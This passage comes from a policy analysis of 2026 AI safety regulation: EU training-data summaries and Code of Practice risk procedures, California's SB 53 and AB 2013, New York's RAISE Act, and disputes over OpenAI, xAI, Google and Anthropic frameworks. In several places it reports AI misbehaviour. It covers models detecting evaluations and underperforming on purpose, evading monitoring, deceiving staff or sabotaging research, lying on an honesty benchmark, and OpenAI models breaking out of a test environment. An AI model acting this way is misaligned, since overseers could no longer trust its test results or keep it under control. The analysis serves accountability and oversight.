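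The published summaries also lack detail. Of the 64 the lab had graded by December, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August, the lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so site owners would not know which ones to block.

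These grades do not measure legal compliance, because the assessors count the template's optional fields as mandatory. A developer can do everything the law requires and still lose marks. The method can also produce generous grades. Bria AI, which trains its image models on licensed data, got an A for usefulness although the template requires it to disclose very little. The missing domain names are better evidence of non-compliance, because the template plainly requires them and anyone can see that they are absent. The AI Office is now investigating compliance with the summary rule.

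### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53, but is much wider in scope. It has no compute or revenue threshold and applies to developers of generative AI systems publicly available to Californians. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) warns that it may also cover companies that materially modify somebody else's model.

California requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of them: the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The EU template has no direct yes-or-no question about copyrighted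 material, but it is stricter about naming data sources, since California has no equivalent of the EU rules on large datasets and the top 10% of domains.

OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures when California's training-data disclosure law took effect. They gave broad descriptions and left out details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Goodwin expected many other developers to copy their approach.

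xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In its request for an injunction, xAI argued that the law was too vague and took its valuable data without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported.

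Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, so developers must still comply. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that this was not a ruling that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Supporters of the law filed their briefs in July, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision later in 2026.

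### Vagueness and trade secrets

Rights holders think the European rules themselves concede too much, regardless of how developers fill in the template. In *AI* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists accused the European Commission of giving in to large technology companies and complained that the federation had repeatedly asked for more detailed duties. The Commission says the summaries will help rights holders judge how far developers have met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. A publisher can hardly do that with OpenAI's summary, because it cannot check its own opt-out against a list of the sites OpenAI scraped.

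xAI makes the developers' case most forcefully. It says that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data. A competitor that could read the results would get the benefit of that search for nothing. CAIDP, which supports AB 2013, objects that much of what xAI wants to protect is personal data and copyrighted material that it took from other people. That does not settle the matter, because American law can protect a compilation as a trade secret even if its parts are public.

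The argument for secrecy is strongest for the mix of data and for privately obtained datasets, and the EU template already protects most of that information. The argument is weaker for the domains a developer scraped, because site owners can already see a named crawler's visits in their own logs, and a list of domains ranked by volume reveals little about which sites improved the model. Developers probably also want to withhold that list because it would help people sue them.

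xAI has meanwhile published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice, and the AI Accountability Lab gave both a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades. xAI could reply that these summaries leave out the parts it considers secret.

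## How developers must assess risk

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure for assessing what harm a model with systemic risk could do. A technical file describes how the developer built the model but does not cover this harm. California and New York have no comparable procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

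The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. That is why it demands more than most companies could manage. Signatories must complete the full procedure before they place a model on the EU market. They also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests testing each time effective compute doubles.

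### Identifying risks and building scenarios

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm: the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for software flaws.
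- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists many examples, including major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health, environmental harm, economic insecurity and the concentration of power. Each signatory considers what its model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it, and then decides which of these risks, if any, are systemic.

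For each systemic risk, the developer then writes scenarios, which are specific ways the harm could come about. The Code requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail and leaves the rest to the developer. The scenarios determine what the developer tests. If they include only lone amateurs, the developer will test for the kind of help an amateur needs and may miss what the model could do for a professional gang.

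### Testing the model

Some of the evidence, such as records of past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, is not specific to the model being assessed. The rest comes mainly from evaluations. These range from simple question sets to "human uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with and without the model to see how much it helps. Signatories must include some open-ended testing, in case the model does something nobody thought to test for.

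The Code requires evaluation results to be sound within the test, a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations and normally requires outside evaluators as well.

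If the decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the safeguards need their own tests. Testers have to attack them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) or by retraining the model not to refuse.

### Estimating the risk and deciding whether to proceed

Next, the developer estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The Code lets it express these estimates as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or with a word such as "moderate". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) therefore wrongly lists quantitative risk indicators among the Code's requirements. Its criticism that the Code gives developers too little practical guidance on implementing these requirements is more convincing.

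The developer then compares the model with the risk tiers in its safety framework, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. For the four mandatory risks, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers do not suit them. In the framework, the developer also outlines the safeguards that each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

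Developers must leave a safety margin between the assessed risk and the limit. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, or that its safeguards will fail. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. This rule can stop a model from being developed, released or used, but the developer both sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them.

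Setting the tiers in advance imposes some discipline, because a developer cannot quietly lower its standards on the day of release. A developer that changes its framework must record how and why. In California, a large developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

### Monitoring after release

Signatories must keep collecting evidence while the model is on the market. They can gather customer feedback, reward people who report flaws, or search online forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the original reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, they must assess the model again. Those reasons can stop holding without retraining, for instance when the model gains new tools or researchers develop better tests. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities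 and behaviour have not changed.

This partly answers a criticism of the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents that plan and act over long periods. The Code does not assume this, but it relies on the developer to notice when risks change.

### One model through the cyber-offence steps

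The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example is above the EU's threshold, so a signatory that developed it would have to follow this procedure. The results and estimates below are invented. A dagger (†) marks every figure that the developer chooses or guesses for itself.

1. The developer writes a scenario in which a gang of five† people with ordinary hacking skills uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.
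2. It adopts a tier from METR's example framework. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, with 50%† reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight† hours. The developer decides that anyone may use a model below the tier, but only customers with verified identities may use the hacking abilities of a model that reaches it.
3. It sets a safety margin of 10† percentage points, so it will treat the tier as reached at 40%†.
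4. Testers give a version of the model without refusals a set of hacking tools, and run it 10† times on each of 60† challenges. It succeeds in 234 of 600 attempts, or 39%.
5. The developer assumes that 40† gangs a year would try the attack, that the model raises each gang's chance of success from 2%† to 5%†, and that a successful attack costs €30 million†. This gives 1.2 extra successful attacks a year and €36 million in extra damage. It assumes that safeguards would prevent 90%† of the damage, which leaves €3.6 million.
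6. The developer considers this acceptable, and 39% is below its 40%† line, so it releases the model to everyone.
7. Three months later, an outside researcher publishes better software for running the model as a hacking agent. With it, the model solves 46% of the challenges. The developer now has to assess the model again and, under its own rules, restrict access to the hacking abilities.

Only the test scores are measured, and even they depend on which challenges the developer picked. With a margin of 15 points, the first score would have put the model over the threshold.

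A margin of 10 points also looks too small. If the model tends to solve a given challenge either every time or never, ten attempts reveal little more than one, and chance in the selection of the 60 challenges could move the score by about 12 points in either direction. That is more than the margin, which also has to cover future improvements and failed safeguards. An official could raise this objection but could not cite a number in the Code that the developer had failed to meet.

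### The lighter path for similar models

A developer can skip parts of the procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially add to the risk.
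- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The developer then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies on every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

This is a sensible way to save work when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be the reference without having gone through the Code's procedure, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore qualify by being no riskier than an old one that nobody had assessed to the Code's standards. If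 a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the procedure it skipped.

### What California and New York require instead

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it "approaches" the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and the review of both before release. New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics. New York's wording leaves less room for vague answers, but neither law requires scenarios, an estimate of probability, a safety margin, or any particular test.

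In the cyber example, the developer could satisfy this part of either law by publishing its 50% threshold and explaining how it tests whether a model reaches it. The developer would then have to follow what it published. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that hid the 46% result while publicly calling the model safe could violate this rule.

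The hospital scenario would probably fall outside both laws, even if the model were large enough for them to apply. A gang is directing the attack, so the model is not acting without human oversight, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

A developer that operates in both markets may follow the European procedure anyway. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's Californian framework and the public summary of its European one.

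### How far to trust the test results

All of these assessments rely on evaluations, which can easily miss an ability a model has. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule that out. The Code does not clearly require such a cautious use of the safety margin.

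A more troubling problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and testers must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise this. OpenAI expects that even models in its lowest tier for loss of control can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may underperform if told to. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. It is hard to see how a developer could show that a model had not reached the middle tier, since a model that had reached it could also produce a good result.

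Test conditions can mislead even when the model is not behaving deceptively. Gardhouse and colleagues recount Anthropic's experiments in 2025 with an AI agent that ran an office vending machine. The first version lost money, but after Anthropic improved the model and the oversight, the agent did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The stakes were small and models have improved since, but the good result in Anthropic's offices did not carry over to the newspaper's.

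Tests can also become too easy. Failing one of OpenAI's quick evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but passing does not prove that it has. Once every new model passes, the test no longer rules anything out, and the developer needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as trials with human experts. This is a particular problem for the lighter path, because an old model and a new one that both score 98% on an easy benchmark look equally dangerous, even if the new one is far more capable. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks to prevent this, so developers have to keep replacing them.

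A flawed assessment can still help people make decisions when it finds a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability, however flawed the elicitation was. Repeating a test under the same conditions also shows whether a new model is more capable than the last, at least until the test becomes too easy. A result that finds no dangerous capability deserves much less trust, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. But a developer needs such a result to justify a release, and it has a commercial reason to stop testing once it gets one.

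### From test scores to probabilities

Even with a perfect test, the developer would still have to guess much of what it needs to estimate risk. In the cyber example, a score of 39% does not imply that a gang's chance of success rises from 2% to 5%. The developer guessed that increase and the number of gangs. If it had assumed 100 gangs and a rise from 2% to 10%, it would have estimated the extra damage at €240 million a year instead of €36 million from the same test score.

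There is no agreed method for this step. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers an unofficial way to do part of it. The researchers matched 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and those harms to the Code's four mandatory risks. Their software tests every model under the same fixed conditions and produces an overall score for each risk. This makes models easier to compare, but the score is not a probability of harm, because benchmarks don't measure how many people will try to misuse a model or how well their targets can defend themselves. The researchers also used their own judgement to select the benchmarks.

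Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four risks to estimate. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its public framework has no measurable tier for manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to have one. OpenAI may be right that monitoring works better, since influence campaigns depend heavily on who runs them and who sees them, but monitoring finds the harm only after it has begun.

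### No legal level of acceptable risk

None of the three laws states how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system meets such a standard.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers' judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive, and when to stop testing look technical but are really positions on safety. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, so that officials could see and compare them without dictating the answers. The Code already requires signatories to justify their criteria to the AI Office, but a common classification would make it easier to see when one company accepts a risk that another considers too dangerous.

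*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. It has a good case, because a developer earns the revenue from a release while hospitals and their patients bear much of the risk.

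The main argument for leaving the decision to developers is that the science is too immature for a numerical legal limit to be useful. Suppose the law capped the extra damage from cyberattacks at €10 million a year for each model. With safeguards, the model would cause €3.6 million in damage under the developer's first set of guesses, but €24 million under the second. A developer could get under the cap by changing its assumptions, so a limit on probability or expected damage would achieve little until regulators also controlled the method of calculation.

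A limit on capability would avoid that difficulty. A regulator could set the tier and the test itself, for example by requiring companies to verify customers for any model that solves half of a secret set of eight-hour hacking challenges. The regulator would have to keep writing new challenges and would sometimes set the threshold too high or too low, but the same threshold would apply to every company.

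### Harms outside the lists

The table compares the harms that the Code and the two state laws cover.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Always assessed | Covered if the model gives expert-level help and the harm is large enough |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered if the harm is large enough |
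| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Always assessed if large-scale | Covered if the harm is large enough |
| Cyberattack by people using a model as a tool | Always assessed if large-scale | Not covered |
| Manipulation of voters or the public | Always assessed if large-scale | Not covered |
| Discrimination | Considered, but the developer may rule it out | Not covered |
| Damage to public mental health | Considered, but the developer may rule it out | Not covered |
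| Job losses | Considered only as part of "economic security" | Not covered |
| Many small harms that add up | No separate category | Not covered without a single large incident |

Under the Code, a developer can admit that its model discriminates and still readily argue that this is not a systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also reject job applicants because of their sex or race. An official could reply that a more capable model will make far more of these decisions, but the definition makes that argument hard to win.

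Other laws address some of these issues. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover areas such as employment, law enforcement and the courts, so they would apply to a biased hiring tool. However, Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also find the Act inadequate on the fairness of AI agents' decisions and on who benefits from agents.

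Most US state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Other state measures address companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, according to another law firm, ZwillGen (2025). The RAISE Act adds to duties under other laws without replacing them, so a developer cannot use it as a defence against a discrimination claim.

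Labour effects get much less attention. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply to an employer's decision to hire nobody because a model can do the work. A developer could treat mass unemployment as a threat to economic security under the Code, but the Code gives no guidance on how to estimate that threat or what safeguards would reduce it.

The American laws cover only single incidents, so they exclude harm that builds up slowly. Developers can easily miss such harm under the Code too. Suppose ten companies' chatbots give slightly bad financial advice, and 30 million people lose €50 each, or €1.5 billion in total. Because each developer assesses only its own model, each could find itself responsible for only about €150 million of the loss, spread over 3 million customers who may never notice.

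## Published safety frameworks and model reports

Developers record their risk assessments in two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how a developer handles severe risks across all its models, and a model report gives the developer's findings for one model. California and New York require developers to publish both. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers send the full versions to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most.

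The American laws rely more on these documents, because the main rule a developer must obey is the framework it writes for itself. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by failing to follow its own framework, but OpenAI says it complied.

### What a framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics:

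- how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- the thresholds by which it identifies dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when its assessments call for them
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- when it updates the framework, and when it considers a model changed enough to need a new report
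- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- how it identifies and responds to reportable incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, covers the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

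Unlike the two states, the Code requires developers that sign it to explain how much risk they accept. A signatory's framework must set out its criteria for acceptable risk and the reasons for them, in addition to the risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts and testing points already described. The framework must also state who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to release a model.

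OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves both California and the EU, runs to about 20 pages. It is most specific about security. OpenAI encrypts model weights, logs access to them, and runs models in isolated environments with limited outward connections by default. The framework is less specific about risk. OpenAI sorts models into tiers "where appropriate and practicable", ties no particular safeguard to any tier, and relies partly on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached one. It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. When deciding whether to accept a risk, it reviews the tiers and allows for safety margins, but the framework does not specify the acceptable levels or the size of the margins.

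### What a model report must contain

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer has to report only seven facts, none of them about the model's dangers: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

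A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can include these summaries in a system card, the document developers already use to describe a new model and its tests.

The EU model report requires much more detail. The signatory must describe how it built the model, how it expects people to use it, and how it intends the model to behave. It must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also provide its evaluation results, random samples of what the model did in the evaluations, and any reports by outside evaluators. An official can therefore examine some of the raw evidence, while a reader in California has only the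 developer's summary.

Both states also require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer defines that term in its framework. A dispute over Google shows how much the definition can matter. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model works on a problem for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

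Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on that model. The timing supports this inference but does not prove it, and some of the gain in Deep Think's score must come from longer thinking. But Google's clause applies to changes in performance, whichever model is underneath, and a score that more than doubled seems material.

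### Deadlines, readers and redactions

| Document | Deadline | Readers | What the developer may leave out | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, California and New York | In place from 1 January 2026 in California and 1 January 2027 in New York | Public | Trade secrets, and anything whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
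| Transparency report, California and New York | At or before release | Public | The same | A new report for each substantially modified version |
| Framework, EU Code | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | AI Office, within five working days; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Nothing from the AI Office's copy; commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards from the summary | Yearly review at least; a log of changes and reasons |
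| Model report, EU Code | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires; from the summary, as above | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold; every six months for the most capable models |

A signatory can skip the six-month update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, an exception that will often apply in a fast-moving industry.

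An American developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing but cannot judge whether the developer had good reason to remove it. Neither statute requires developers to routinely send the full text to the state. New York's new office may consider a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks, which would help if it covered unredacted copies.

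### A company's own rules as law

California and New York require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The company therefore writes the standard it must follow, which is normally the job of a legislature or an agency. The state can then enforce what the company wrote. New York's statute expressly lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations that can bring a penalty.

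Both states also ban frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

This exception protects only statements. Suppose a developer honestly and reasonably misreads its framework, skips a required test, and announces that it has complied. The announcement is lawful, but the developer has still violated its duty to follow the framework, because that duty has no good-faith exception.

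The scheme can reward vague promises. Suppose two large developers have equally capable models that each solve 46% of a set of hacking challenges. One developer's framework restricts access to any model that solves at least 40%. The other's provides for "appropriate" safeguards in light of all the evidence. If both release their models without restrictions, the first developer has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the danger to the public is the same.

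Some statements in OpenAI's framework are worded so that OpenAI cannot break them. On outside assessors, one of the ten required topics, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That addresses the topic, but OpenAI could consult no one and still be following its framework.

The duty to justify changes discourages developers from making their frameworks vaguer. A developer that replaced its 40% threshold with "appropriate safeguards" would have to publish the new version and its reasons, and journalists and competitors could compare the two texts. But the duty applies only to material changes, so a company does not have to justify a framework that was vague from the start. Nobody has to approve the reasons, and the developer has 30 days to give them, so it could relax a threshold and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

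In New York, a developer also violates the law if it fails to publish a "compliant document". An official could argue that a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" does not comply because it describes nothing in detail. That argument would be much harder to make in California, where the developer need only describe how it "approaches" each topic.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's first full framework shows what happens when a developer commits itself to a number. The company published it in August 2025, six months after its own deadline, as Gallagher recounts. It barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will contradict that belief under pressure.

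A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding agent, since it acts on a computer instead of only talking. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the share of dishonest answers, because only that could fall just under the limit.)

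SB 53 was not yet law when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, so the company broke at most a voluntary promise. Under today's rules, xAI would have a defence only if its framework limited the threshold to general-purpose assistants, or if the model took too little computation to count as a frontier model, since SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models. Gallagher describes no such limit in the framework, but a small, fast model could quite possibly fall below the computation cutoff. If neither defence held, the violation would be plain, because 71.9 is above the threshold of 50.

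The Grok 4.1 result shows that a precise rule can still be weak, because a model can lie in almost half of the tests and pass. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points in either direction, so a result of 49% gives little assurance that the model is under the limit. A developer that took the threshold seriously would have wanted a safety margin.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

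OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that predates the new laws. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. These safeguards protect against misalignment, which here means a model working against its developer, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

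The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. A neighbouring column describes the danger that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

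OpenAI interprets the safeguards column as including the autonomy condition. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both abilities. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Critics found the clause unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said so publicly, as did the commentary *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The best independent evidence is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published in April 2025, before the dispute. It summarised the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at High cyber capability, and added "probably". This matches the Midas Project's reading,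 but with slight doubt.

For the Midas Project to be right, four things have to be true:

- The safeguards column means what it states, without a condition borrowed from the column beside it.
- OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. The framework does not define that, but the system card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex through standard tools.
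- The protections OpenAI had in place fell short. OpenAI came close to admitting this. Its monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment.
- The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework at the time. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, and its reported replies dispute the meaning of the clause and not its legal force.

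OpenAI's reading holds only if the autonomy condition carries over and GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy. The evidence on autonomy is mixed. The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular.

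OpenAI could not settle the matter because, by its own account, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* argues that it should have treated autonomy the same way.

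One argument the framework accepts as protection against a misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the plain reading and written a safeguards report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy to do severe harm, but it did not. There was little evidence to support that argument.

The critics' reading is better, because a rule in a column of requirements should apply as written. The neighbouring column can explain the rule's purpose without narrowing it. OpenAI's strongest reply is that the column's contents are labelled "guidelines" in its heading and that the framework lets the company's leadership accept remaining risks. A court might accept that argument, but then hardly anything in the framework would be binding.

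Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so a developer can publish an unclear sentence and later explain what it meant. By calling the explanation a clarification, the developer also avoids the duty to publish a justification, which applies only to modifications. OpenAI could have changed its framework before the release and published its reasons within 30 days, which would have made the Midas Project's complaint much weaker.

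OpenAI may have a better defence against the charge of misleading the public. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Anyone who reads the whole document learns about the problem. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* argues that OpenAI broke the law, but also that it is unfair for SB 53 to expose the company to punishment for making a good commitment and being honest about missing it.

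In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) again raised the question about the same misalignment safeguards. California's Attorney General has neither confirmed nor denied an investigation into the February allegation.

### A second document for the law

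On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". The company still uses its Preparedness Framework for everything else, including practices that go further than the law requires. OpenAI therefore presents the detailed Preparedness Framework as voluntary and the looser Frontier Governance Framework as its legal framework.

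The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework define the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words. It covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework calls this level "Critical" and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework calls it Tier 3 and has no such rule.

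Anthropic had done something similar a few months earlier. In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to apply certain safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. Because that policy was not its legal framework, SB 53 arguably did not require the company to justify the change.

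Explaining Anthropic's change of policy, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a fair argument for softer commitments, because a firm promise to stop gives staff a reason to find that the condition for stopping has not been met, which can corrupt the tests that the rest of the policy depends on. But a company that drops the promise gives the public no assurance that it will stop.

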